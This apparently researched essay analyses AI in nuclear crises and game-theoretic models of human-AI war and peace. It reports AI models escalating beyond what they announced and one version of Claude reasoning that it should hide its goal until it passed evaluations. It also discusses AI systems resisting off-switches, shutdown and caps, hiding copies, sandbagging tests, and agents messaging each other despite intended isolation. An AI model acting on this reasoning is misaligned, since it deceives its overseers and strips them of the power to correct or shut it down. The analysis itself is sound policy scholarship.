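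The models' announcements also misled their opponents. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle range, where nuclear weapons came into play, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and its opponents never adjusted, although they could see its record. A game between two copies of Claude ended after seven turns, while in a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side used a nuclear weapon in 40 turns. These are single games in different scenarios, but they suggest that the danger may depend on which two systems face each other, and a government can't control which system its enemy buys.

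### How far the rules explain the result

Payne's scoring favours escalation. After each turn, territory shifts towards the side that chose the more forceful action, and a large enough lead wins the game. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but the score includes no penalty for millions of deaths. A model playing to win should therefore keep escalating rather than concede. This makes the 25% figure weak evidence about whether nuclear threats would deter in a real crisis. Even to tell whether the threats had any effect within the game, we would need to compare that figure with how often opponents de-escalated after conventional attacks.

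The prompts matter too. Payne reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, the models discussed acting before the balance shifted, as the theory of preventive war predicts. But the rising power's instructions included a warning that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that warning when it decided to escalate. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior. Payne acknowledges this, but thinks the models' consistency across scenarios makes this explanation less likely.

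Human players in a wargame don't face real deaths either, and they are often bolder than real leaders, so the most useful comparison would be between people and models in the same game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that did this for a US–China crisis without nuclear options. The models' answers could be more aggressive than those of national security experts, and they changed when the researchers altered the scenario. Payne adds that the models took little account of differences between opponents. Nobody has run his nuclear game with people, so he compares the models with history. No state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, though he notes that this may partly reflect luck.

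### The same question, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI wrote 151 short scenarios instead of running a game. They put different countries in the deciding role and asked eight models to choose a course of action from a fixed list. Each model answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers in total.

In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

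GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the contrast with Payne's results. Part of the contrast comes from counting games instead of individual answers. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 28% of games of average length. GPT-5.2 did so in 64% of games. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to an opponent that keeps attacking, a score to win and a deadline, all of which have rough equivalents in real crises.

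These systems often gave inconsistent answers, which is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use them as advisers. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked once would see a single recommendation with a sensible explanation and no sign that asking again might produce a different answer.

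However, consistent answers aren't necessarily safe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. Restraint also didn't carry over from one subject to another. Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when North Korea was the deciding country and 10% when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since some countries do rely on early nuclear threats. But an American analyst who used such a model to predict North Korea's behaviour might get an exaggerated version of what Americans have written about the country, and then prepare for an attack that Pyongyang wasn't planning.

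Some of the models' apparent hostility to arms control came from the fixed list of answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the arms control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The researchers have no human answers to the same questions, so they can't say whether experts would agree with one another more often than the models did.

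### Advising and deciding

In these experiments the model's choice was final or stood alone, but in a real government officials could reject it, which should filter out many bad recommendations. An AI adviser could still subtly steer officials toward a bad decision through the options it presents and the way it describes the enemy's intentions. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported the worry that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received false information. No experiment described here measured how often officials would follow such advice.

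According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for such control at a meeting in Lima, the first time American and Chinese leaders had done so jointly. Their statement wasn't a treaty and provided for no inspections, and an inspector would in any case struggle to prove that a launch system had no automatic mode.

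The promise is still easier to keep than most, because a government has its own reasons for not wanting a machine to start a nuclear war. The main reason to break it would be to make retaliation certain. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that people may find nuclear threats more credible when an automated system backs them, since retaliation wouldn't depend on a person's nerve. A small state that feared the sudden death of its leaders might find this attractive, but it would risk an accidental launch for as long as the system was on. Even a 0.1% chance each year adds up to about 5% over 50 years.

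These pledges cover the final decision, but they don't prevent AI from judging whether an attack has begun, ranking targets or drafting the options a president sees.

### What Geneva produced

Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons concern different decisions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes these as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human involvement. The person who switches one on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Not all autonomous weapons use AI. The term also excludes drones whose operators choose every target.

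States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a 1980 convention on conventional arms. On 21 November 2026, the convention's 128 members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the month before, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations.

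About 100 countries pushed for binding rules in Geneva. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that this is why a proposal from Brazil, Austria and five other countries to open treaty negotiations failed. By the end of 2026, the talks had produced a mandate and an agreed list of possible elements, but no new limit on any weapon.

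Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might do little for crisis stability. Campaigners for one mainly want to protect civilians and keep someone accountable for each attack. A ban on weapons that target people would serve those aims, but it might allow automated air defences or drones that attack only other drones, and these could still set off escalation. An AI that advises a general to bomb an airfield isn't an autonomous weapon, because the general gives the order.

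### A person with a few minutes

Most of these commitments depend on a human in the loop, someone who must approve an action before it happens. Whether that person makes a crisis safer depends on what information they have that the machine lacks.

In the first example, an alarm from the warning system means a 50% chance of a real attack. Suppose an officer has to confirm each alarm but sees only the system's own display, and confirms 95% of alarms whether they are true or false. The confirmation adds no information, so the chance of a real attack is still 50%. Now suppose the officer has a separate source of evidence and confirms 95% of true alarms but only 20% of false ones. Confirmation raises the chance of a real attack to about 83%, and rejection lowers it to about 6%. The state that would strike on a 10% suspicion therefore holds back when the officer rejects an alarm.

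In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Petrov was useful because he could check the report against ground radar, which hadn't confirmed the launch, and against his own view that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also doubted the new satellite system enough to trust that view.

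Twenty years later, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew, who had very little time to decide, accepted the identification and shot the jet down, killing both men on board. The Federation of American Scientists calls the tendency to accept a machine's output automation bias. It may well grow as AI improves, since an officer who has seen a system be right many times will find it harder to overrule.

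Requiring human approval therefore restores some stability only if the government also provides time and independent evidence. Nuclear retaliation allows the most time, because a state whose submarines can survive an attack doesn't have to respond within minutes. Its leaders can wait to see whether explosions confirm the warning. Missile defence allows the least time, because waiting for approval may mean being hit. Armies could limit full automation to missile defence and require a person to approve any attack on an enemy's territory, although the Tornado shootdown shows that even a defensive system can kill the wrong people.

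The Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review and human-factors testing for AI used near nuclear weapons, which means studying how people behave when they work with it. A simple test would be to feed a system false alarms during drills and count how often the officers overrule it. If they almost never do, the human in the loop isn't an effective check. The statement that Biden and Xi made in 2024 doesn't require any such test or specify how many minutes a human needs to make a decision.

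## Could humans and AI systems settle their conflicts without war?

Petrov and the Patriot crew had to decide how far to trust a machine. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein instead considers AI systems that could decide for themselves whether to fight. He applies the bargaining model to them and accepts that some settlement would be better for both sides than war, but doubts that humans and AI systems could agree on one or trust each other to keep it.

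### What Goldstein assumes

Goldstein's argument rests on the three assumptions mentioned earlier: conflicting goals, strategic reasoning and roughly human-level power.

Goldstein expects conflicting goals because developers can't simply write a goal into a system. They reward certain behaviour during training, and the system may learn to pursue something else. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of an AI trained on a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for hitting balloons, so it learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same balloons repeatedly. A goal doesn't have to be hostile to cause conflict, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more computing power, and a system can't pursue its goal once someone shuts it down. Even perfectly obedient AI systems could come into conflict if rival groups each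 built one to serve their own interests.

An AI that couldn't reason strategically wouldn't see a shutdown coming, so people could stop it easily. Goldstein also assumes that both sides act rationally, because he is looking for reasons they might fight even if neither makes a mistake.

The assumption about power may not hold for long. If AI went from clearly weaker than humans to clearly stronger within a few months, there would be little time to negotiate. Salib and Goldstein reply that the range between clearly weaker and clearly stronger is very wide, because an AI could outperform people at most tasks and still need something from them.

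### An enemy without a government

Wars require organisation, and AI systems have no government, but Goldstein suggests that they might form one. They could vote online, pool money in digital currencies and use cyberattacks to punish members who broke the rules. He imagines them first going on strike against the companies that employ them, then jointly funding research that benefits them all, and later running tax-funded police forces. A large corporation run by AI systems could develop in a similar way.

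He also argues that AI systems could fight a war without a government of their own. Most wars today are civil wars, and poorly coordinated rebels can do great damage to a state, especially a weak one. If AI systems won a civil war in a weak country, they could gain a state of their own.

This answers the objection about war but makes peace harder to reach. If thousands of separate systems are fighting, a deal with one doesn't bind the others, and nobody can make them all stop. Humans are divided too, so an AI that reached an agreement with the US government would still have to worry about the Chinese government and the company that owned its computers.

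### Misjudging the other side

War can break out when two sides disagree about who would win. Goldstein gives many reasons why the outcome of a war with AI would be hard to predict. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war. Nobody has fought such a war before, and much of it might take place inside computer networks. Biological weapons would threaten people but not software. AI systems also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and their developers know little about how the systems choose strategies.

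Two sides that were equally unsure might still agree on the odds of victory, so Goldstein has to show that their estimates would differ. He thinks humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence in very different ways, and that each would have a reason to bluff. He also expects many people to assume that AI will always obey, and so to regard victory as certain.

Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of whatever is in dispute. Human leaders who are certain of winning will demand at least 80% of the total. An AI that gives itself a 40% chance will demand at least 32%, which is 40% of what would be left. These demands add up to 112%, so no settlement can satisfy both. There would be room for a deal only if the AI put its chance of winning below 25%.

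Humans have an advantage against an AI that they lack against human opponents, because they can run copies of it in thousands of simulated conflicts and see what it does. But an AI that recognised that it was being tested might hide its strength to avoid being restricted, or exaggerate it to get better terms.

### Deals that change who is stronger

Even if both sides agreed about their present strength, humans would expect AI to grow stronger and demand more later. This is the same commitment problem that can lead a declining state to start a preventive war. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift in power: language models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, the models sometimes acquire an ability suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly do the research that improves AI.

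A sudden increase in one side's power is especially dangerous because it leaves no time for the step-by-step concessions that can keep the peace during a gradual shift. One such increase came in 1955, when Czechoslovakia sold arms to Egypt. Israel attacked Egypt the next year.

Some apparent jumps in AI ability come from steady progress. An AI that gets each step of a ten-step operation right 80% of the time will complete the operation about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. This modest improvement at each step would make the AI a much more dangerous opponent. Tests of the component skills could therefore give some warning of a jump in military strength.

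Two disputes would be particularly hard to settle because any compromise would change the balance of power. One is over an off-switch. Suppose an AI has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. War is then worth 40% of the prize to the AI, so humans might offer it half if it accepts an off-switch. But if the switch cuts its chance of winning to 10%, war is worth only 8% of the prize to it afterwards. Humans could then take back most of what they had promised without giving the AI a reason to fight, and an AI that foresaw this would refuse the switch.

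The other dispute is over whether AI systems may improve themselves. If self-improvement raised the AI's chance of winning a war from 50% to 80%, it could later demand at least 0.64 of the prize instead of 0.4. Humans might allow only limited improvement, but if that raised its chance to 65%, it could still demand at least 0.52 and would be in a better position to ask for further improvement. The best hope might be to take very small steps, with each side giving something in return and checking the results before the next step, though this would fail if a small step produced a large jump.

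### A war without borders or civilians

Wars often stay limited. In the Korean War, the United States and China fought each other in Korea without trying to conquer each other's territory. Goldstein, following Schelling, attributes this kind of restraint to focal points, which are obvious solutions that each side expects the other to choose. For example, players who have to pick the same positive number without talking tend to pick 1. In war, a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons can serve as a limit that each side expects the other to respect.

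Goldstein uses a simple game to show why these expectations matter. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side faces the same choice.

| The side's choice | Enemy fights a total war | Enemy fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Limited war | 0 | 0.4 |

If both fight a limited war, each gets 0.4, the best result in the table. But a side that shows restraint against an enemy that doesn't gets nothing. If q is the chance that the enemy will show restraint, a limited war is the better choice when

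0.4q > 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q),

which means that q has to be above 0.5. Each side will hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Mutual restraint and mutual total war are both stable, and shared focal points help by raising q.

Many familiar focal points depend on some similarity between the two sides. An army spares enemy civilians partly because its own civilians are vulnerable. AI systems might have no civilians, and any of them might be able to fight. They might also have no cities, and some of their data centres could be in human cities, where humans couldn't attack them without killing people nearby. Distance makes it hard for countries on different continents to conquer each other, but it would give humans and AI systems much less protection from each other.

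The game can also represent this asymmetry. Suppose an AI has hidden copies of itself all over the world, so that mutual total war would leave it with 0.25 instead of 0.1. It should then show restraint only if it is more than 71% sure that humans will. Humans would still need to be only 50% sure of the AI's restraint, but knowing that the AI's threshold is higher would make them less confident that it will show restraint. If total war were a disaster that left each side with 0.02, each would need to be only 17% sure of the other's restraint.

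A possible reply to Goldstein is that language models learn from human writing, including the Geneva Conventions and histories of limited wars, so such an AI would probably recognise the same stopping places as a human general. This shared knowledge would help both sides keep to limits that the AI had its own reasons to respect, such as sparing a power grid they both used. It would do less to protect hospitals and schools if the AI had nothing similar for humans to spare in return.

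### Goldstein's remedies

To prevent misjudgement, Goldstein recommends better tests of military abilities, more research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and wargames. However, an AI may try to fool the tests. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude. This model reasoned that it should hide its true goal until it had passed its evaluations. Methods that examine a system's internal workings would be harder to fool than tests of its behaviour. But even accurate results could lead to war, because humans might attack if they learned that AI was about to overtake them.

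Goldstein also proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities and limiting the use of AI to improve AI. This addresses the power shift most directly, but one country or company can't do it alone. A state that capped its own systems might fall behind a rival that didn't, and an international cap would be hard to enforce because AI is difficult to inspect. The AI might also have reason to resist the cap. Still, even a limit that only slowed the shift would give both sides more time to renegotiate.

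To create focal points, Goldstein suggests making AI systems more like humans. Some could have physical bodies, and developers could keep military systems distinct from civilian ones. Humans could give AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a conflict might concern its borders instead of everyone's survival. He also adapts the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a price list for acts of war. Each human city would correspond to a computing cluster, which humans would destroy if AI destroyed the city. The list would deter an AI only if losing the cluster hurt it, and an AI with copies elsewhere might not care much.

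Giving AI systems a territory would also strengthen them, since they would gain a secure place to build data centres and learn to govern themselves. Goldstein's other proposals would instead divide them. He suggests using many different designs, so that AI systems find it hard to act together, and giving each a strong loyalty to an existing country. A government would probably have to choose between keeping AI systems divided and giving them a state that could negotiate for all of them.

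His proposal for political institutions relies on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other. AI systems could become citizens of existing democracies or form a democratic state. But an AI system that wanted to win an election could copy itself to create a million more voters. A country could prevent this by fixing the AI share of the vote, but if the share were small, the AI systems might see little reason to accept the results. Democratic peace might also not extend to AI. Human voters may oppose a war because they and their children could die in it, and an AI with backups might not have that reason.

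Some of Goldstein's concerns are about human behaviour. A government might blame AI for unemployment and start a conflict to distract the public, which some historians think is why Argentina's rulers invaded the Falklands in 1982. People may also treat AI systems so badly that their relationship resembles an ethnic conflict. Partly for this reason, he is interested in giving AI systems some legal rights, especially rights that would let them trade.

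### The game under present law

Salib and Goldstein develop the idea of trade in much more detail. They begin with current law, which treats an AI system as property. Its owner can delete it, retrain it or make it work all day, and the police and courts will support the owner.

A company has good reason to replace an AI whose goals only partly match its own. If the goals overlap by 40%, a replacement with an 80% overlap would be much more valuable to the company. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, but other people share the danger if the old AI fights back. The AI can't achieve its goals after deletion or retraining, so it has a reason to disable anyone who might help the company.

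The next table shows one side's payoffs in their game. "Attack" means anything that would permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, including humans shutting down or retraining an AI.

| The side's choice | Other side attacks | Other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 3,000 |

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. If neither attacked, each would get 3,000. Unlike Goldstein's limited-war game, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so trusting the other side isn't enough to make restraint worthwhile.

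The numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Threats of legal punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

### Why protection from deletion may fail

A simple remedy would be to forbid humans from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent. Humans could still make it spend nearly all its time working for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, when the AI obeys and humans exploit it, this protection raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' from 5,000 to 3,500.

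The AI now prefers obeying, which gets it 1,500, to attacking, which gets it 1,000. Humans still prefer exploiting the AI, which gets them 3,500, to leaving it alone, which gets them 3,000. The result is peaceful, but oddly, humans would be less safe if they were kinder and left the AI alone, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by keeping the peace.

This peace also depends on the exact numbers. The protection has to be worth more than 1,000 to the AI, or it will attack. It also has to reduce humans' payoff by less than 2,000, or they will stop exploiting the AI and leave themselves open to attack. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would accept losing no more than 999, and no level of protection would work.

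The promise would also be hard to believe. Everything the AI gains from this protection comes at human expense, so humans would always be tempted to withdraw it, especially if they expected the AI to become stronger, because attacking would be safer now than later.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. Corporations already have these rights without being human. An AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use for its own purposes, and a court could make either side pay for breaking the agreement.

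The proposed contracts between humans and AI systems would cover ordinary goods and services, and the value of continuing to trade would give both sides a reason to stay at peace. The proposal doesn't include a contract in which the two sides promise not to attack each other, because no court could enforce it. A successful attack might leave nobody to sue and no court to hear the case.

In the example, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends the trade forever. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, so if both expect to make at least that many, peace is worth more to them than victory. Unlike protection from deletion, trade benefits both sides, so neither has to rely on the other's generosity.

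There is some evidence from human conflicts that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A survey of research on trade between countries found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But the trading partners in these cases changed slowly, and neither side could expect to become vastly more capable within a few years.

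The calculation assumes that both sides value later exchanges as much as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later exchanges would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. With a constant discount rate, that is true only if the rate is very low. If each exchange is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. Trade beats a successful attack only if the value falls by less than 0.06% per exchange. With one exchange a day, that allows a fairly high discount rate of about 20% a year. With one a year, almost any impatience would make an attack more attractive. A risk that trade will end for some other reason has the same effect as impatience.

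The model also keeps the value of an attack at 5,000 no matter how long the two sides trade. In practice, successful trade would create more factories, computers and knowledge to seize. For peace to remain worthwhile, the gains from future trade would have to grow along with the value of what an attacker could take.

### Trade doesn't remove the need for trust

Even a long future of trade wouldn't make restraint the best choice against an enemy about to attack. A side that holds back while the other attacks gets nothing, but one that also attacks gets 1,000. Trade therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into the same kind of game as Goldstein's limited war, in which both peace and conflict are stable. If peace is worth V, a side should hold back only if it thinks the probability that the other side will hold back is greater than 1,000/(V − 4,000).

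| Expected number of exchanges | Value of peace | Confidence needed in the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 4,667 | 14,001 | 10% |

Peace is still fragile just past the 5,000 mark, but it becomes much less fragile if both sides expect to trade for two or three times that long.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also stresses trust. It treats relations between humans and AI as a game of this kind and finds three conditions for cooperation missing today: even developers can't see what their systems are trying to achieve, AI systems have no reason to think that humans care about their welfare, and they have no way to respond if humans break an agreement. Enforceable contracts would give AI systems a way to respond, at least in ordinary disputes, but wouldn't reveal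 what those systems are trying to achieve.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* concludes that peace is possible only while the AI expects to do better by cooperating than by fighting. If the AI would do equally well or better by fighting, the only stable outcome in the paper's model is that humans strike first and the AI fights back. Expecting a human attack makes fighting more attractive to the AI, so government talk of mass shutdowns could undo some of the benefit of giving AI systems rights.

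The law might also help by shaping what each side expects of the other. Salib and Goldstein suggest that it could be a focal point even if it couldn't physically restrain either side. If everyone knew that courts upheld contracts with AI systems, an AI would have some reason to expect humans to keep the peace, and years of honoured contracts would strengthen that expectation.

Mutual dependence could have a similar effect without new rights. Suppose an AI needs human technicians to repair its computers, and humans need the AI to run their power grid and supply chains. If a surprise attack were then worth only 2,000 to either side, both would prefer to leave each other alone and get 3,000 each, provided that each was more than 50% sure the other would not attack. This works only if both sides are dependent. If humans could still gain 5,000 by shutting the AI down, they would do so, and the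 AI would attack because it expected them to. The peace would also end if robots replaced the technicians.

### What could humans sell?

Trade can keep the peace only while humans have something that AI systems want. Because of comparative advantage, human labour may keep its value even after AI becomes better at every job. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in income, so she hires an accountant who takes an hour but charges only $300.

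An AI could hire people for the same reason. If a shortage of computer chips limited its work, it might pay humans to maintain its buildings so that it could use every chip for something more valuable. It could pay them in electricity or medical discoveries. But if electricity were the limit, humans would be competing with the AI for it. The AI could do more than humans with the same electricity, so it would have a reason to seize the power stations instead of hiring anyone.

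Comparative advantage explains only why an AI might hire humans instead of doing the work itself. The AI might do better by taking their resources by force or making them work for nothing. The losses it would suffer in fighting and the trade it would give up afterwards stop it from doing so. Salib and Goldstein mention one way to increase the losses from fighting, a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources valuable to AI if AI overthrew humans. The people operating such a system would have to be confident that it would never go off by accident.

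### Rights that make AI stronger

The most serious objection to these rights is that they could speed up the power shift that makes war likely. An AI that can earn money can buy chips, hire people and pay for research. The more successful the trade, the sooner humans might fear that they were about to lose control.

In the earlier two-period example of preventive war, a side that now has an 80% chance of winning attacks if it expects that chance to fall below about 49%. Suppose that AI systems without rights would grow slowly enough to leave humans with a 60% chance. Humans would then keep the peace. But if AI systems had rights and used their earnings to grow faster, cutting that chance to 40%, humans would attack.

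Trade also makes waiting more attractive. In this example, attacking is worth 1.44 to humans and waiting is worth at most 1.36, so they would keep the peace if they expected to gain more than 0.08 from trade, which is only 8% of the prize in one period. But this gain would have to come after the AI had become the stronger side, when it could insist on keeping most of the benefits.

Salib and Goldstein believe that any effect the rights have should, on average, make people safer. They also argue that rights would make punishment possible. An AI with property and a business has something to lose, so governments could fine it for fraud or for accumulating too much power. A limit on how many chips an AI could own might slow the power shift while leaving the AI better off than it would be without rights. The limit would have to be in place early, since an AI that already had enough chips to win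 a war would have little reason to accept it.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that each AI have legal personhood and a right to own the computing power it needs to exist and its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves. Humans could never take this property away. Even an AI that had only pretended to share human values would have reasons to keep the bargain, because the same rules would protect it from other AI systems. These rights would reassure an AI that feared deletion, and that fear is one of the main causes of conflict in Salib and Goldstein's game. They would also rule out the most effective penalties, since a court could fine a dangerous AI but couldn't confiscate the computers it ran on.

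Either proposal would also need the support of companies that now own AI systems outright. Humans as a whole might gain from a safer relationship with AI, but a company that had spent billions of dollars on a system would no longer be entitled to all of its work. A government could compensate the company with a share of the AI's earnings for some years. But if the share were too large, the AI would gain little from trade during those years, when it would still be deciding whether humans meant to keep their promises.

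## Does deterrence survive if AI overtakes humans or escapes their control?

A bargain between humans and AI systems lasts only while the AI would lose something by going to war, and humans may become unable to inflict that loss as AI improves. Threats between states depend on each government controlling its own AI systems. A government without that control can't stop its systems from attacking, however much it fears the consequences.

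### The terms of peace get worse

In the bargaining model, an AI that would win a war with probability p demands at least p(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that the war would destroy. Humans can therefore keep at most 1 − p(1 − d), and they would rather fight than accept less than (1 − p)(1 − d). The table shows how these limits change as the AI gets stronger.

| AI's chance of winning (p) | Share destroyed (d) | Least humans would accept | Most humans could keep |
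|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Peace is possible in every row, but in the last row humans get between 1% and 2% of the total, which is close to what they would get by losing. An AI that could set terms without negotiating would offer them close to 1%.

An AI with a 99% chance of winning a war would still leave humans up to 21% of the prize if the war destroyed a fifth of it. Once the AI is almost certain to win, the most humans can keep is roughly the share that war would destroy, so their bargaining position depends on how much a war would damage what the AI wants, and hardly at all on their chance of winning.

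People with a 2% share would not necessarily be poor. If AI made the economy 200 times larger, 2% of it would be four times everything people produce today. But people would keep that wealth only until the AI found a way to take it with smaller losses.

### When there is nothing left to bargain over

Goldstein leaves vastly superior AI out of his analysis because the losses from conflict shrink as one side's advantage grows. The bargaining range, meaning the set of deals both sides prefer to conflict, is as wide as those losses, so it closes as they approach zero.

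The bargaining range may close sooner because keeping the peace also uses resources. The AI would have to keep watch on humans and leave them land and electricity that it could use more productively. Suppose this reduces the total value to be divided by 2%, while a war would destroy only 1%. The AI demands 98% of the original value and humans demand about 1%, but peace leaves only 98% to divide between them. Similarly, the ants in Goldstein's anthill comparison might accept almost any terms, but negotiating with them would be more trouble than it was worth.

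The calculation assumes that the AI has no concern for people. If it valued their survival at even 3% of the prize, peace would again be the better choice in this example, because of that concern rather than deterrence. If developers could give an AI even a weak concern for people, that might therefore do more to prevent war than any threat humans could still make.

### Ways to keep some leverage

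Humans might also remain able to make war damaging for a long time. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and those factories depend on skilled workers, specialised suppliers and a working power grid. An AI that wrecked human society could lose its source of new hardware. In the table, the maximum share humans can keep is 21% when d is 0.2, compared with 2% when d is 0.01.

This leverage disappears if robots take over the factories. A government could slow that down by requiring that people do certain jobs, but this would make its industry less efficient and give an advantage to a rival that allowed full automation. Countries might therefore give up their leverage over AI to compete with each other.

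Several powerful AI systems might also check one another. Suppose an AI would lose only 1% of the prize by attacking humans, but there is a 20% chance that other AI systems would intervene and destroy half of it. The expected loss rises to 11%, and humans could keep up to about 12%. Fear of what the attacker might do with its gains would be enough reason for the other systems to intervene, even if they didn't like humans.

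Rivals can also divide a weaker neighbour between them. Russia, Prussia and Austria each feared the others' growth, and between 1772 and 1795 they partitioned all of Poland. AI systems may find it even easier to cooperate if they are copies of one model. According to *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, an AND Magazine commentary that draws on BBC reporting, the evaluation organisation METR found after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 that 1,206 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. Those agents were all working on similar tasks, so systems from competing companies might be less cooperative.

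Humans could instead try to settle terms while they are still strong. An agreement that only fixes each side's share would probably not survive, because an AI that accepted 40% when it had an even chance of winning could demand 98% once victory was nearly certain. An agreement that limits how strong the AI can become, such as a cap on its chips, has a better chance of lasting because it slows the shift in power that would give the AI a reason to break it. Governments can also agree with each other on which systems to build, which doesn't rely on any AI's promise.

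Even then, if humans announced a limit years before they could enforce it, they might give an AI both a reason to fight and time to prepare. Goldstein notes that a rising power may attack first if it expects a preventive attack.

### What a threat against an AI needs

A threat works only if the AI values what humans threaten to take. People usually fear death for its own sake, but an AI might care about staying switched on only because that helps it pursue a goal. If another copy can pursue the same goal, the AI loses little when humans shut one copy down. During the Hugging Face attack, AND Magazine reports, some agents persuaded others to end their own runs in order to gather information for the group, which the agents called accepting "permadeath". A threat to end one agent's run would probably not have stopped them. However, they were trying to do well in an evaluation, so their behaviour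 is weak evidence of how a system with long-term goals would respond.

Humans also need a target they can threaten. If an AI had 1,000 hidden copies, and humans had a 99% chance of finding and deleting each one, the chance of deleting them all would be about one in 23,000. Deterrence doesn't always require deleting them all, though. Losing 990 copies would badly set back an AI whose plans need a lot of computing power, but would only delay one that could rebuild from a single copy.

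Copies also make it harder to assign blame. If one copy of a model attacked a power station, humans might punish every copy. That threat could deter the copies as a group if they all had the same goal. If their goals differed, it would give each copy less reason to behave well, because it could be punished for what another copy did.

The AI must also believe that humans will spare it if it complies. Suppose peace is worth 60 to the AI if humans let it carry on, and nothing if they replace it anyway. A successful rebellion is worth 100 and a failed one nothing. With a 10% chance of success, rebellion is worth 10 on average, so the AI complies if it thinks the chance that humans will spare it is above about 17%. If its chance of success rises to 50%, that threshold rises to about 83%. Humans would therefore have to become more trustworthy as the AI became more powerful. AI companies now replace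 their models every few months, which gives an AI reason to doubt that it would be spared.

Finally, the two sides need some way to communicate. Predd and colleagues describe four RAND exercises about a worldwide attack by rogue AI agents that sent no messages and had no known motive. Participants wanted to understand the agents' goals and work out how to communicate with them. Without communication, a government can't tell an AI which acts would bring punishment, or offer it anything for stopping.

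### Shutdown and punishment

A government that has suffered bombing or sanctions still exists afterwards, so it can change its policy and its enemy can then stop. Shutting down an AI removes the party whose behaviour the threat was meant to change, so it works more like disarmament than punishment. It could warn other AI systems, if they learned of it and cared. Humans can also impose milder penalties, such as reducing an AI's computing power or removing its network access. These resemble sanctions because humans can reverse them when the AI complies.

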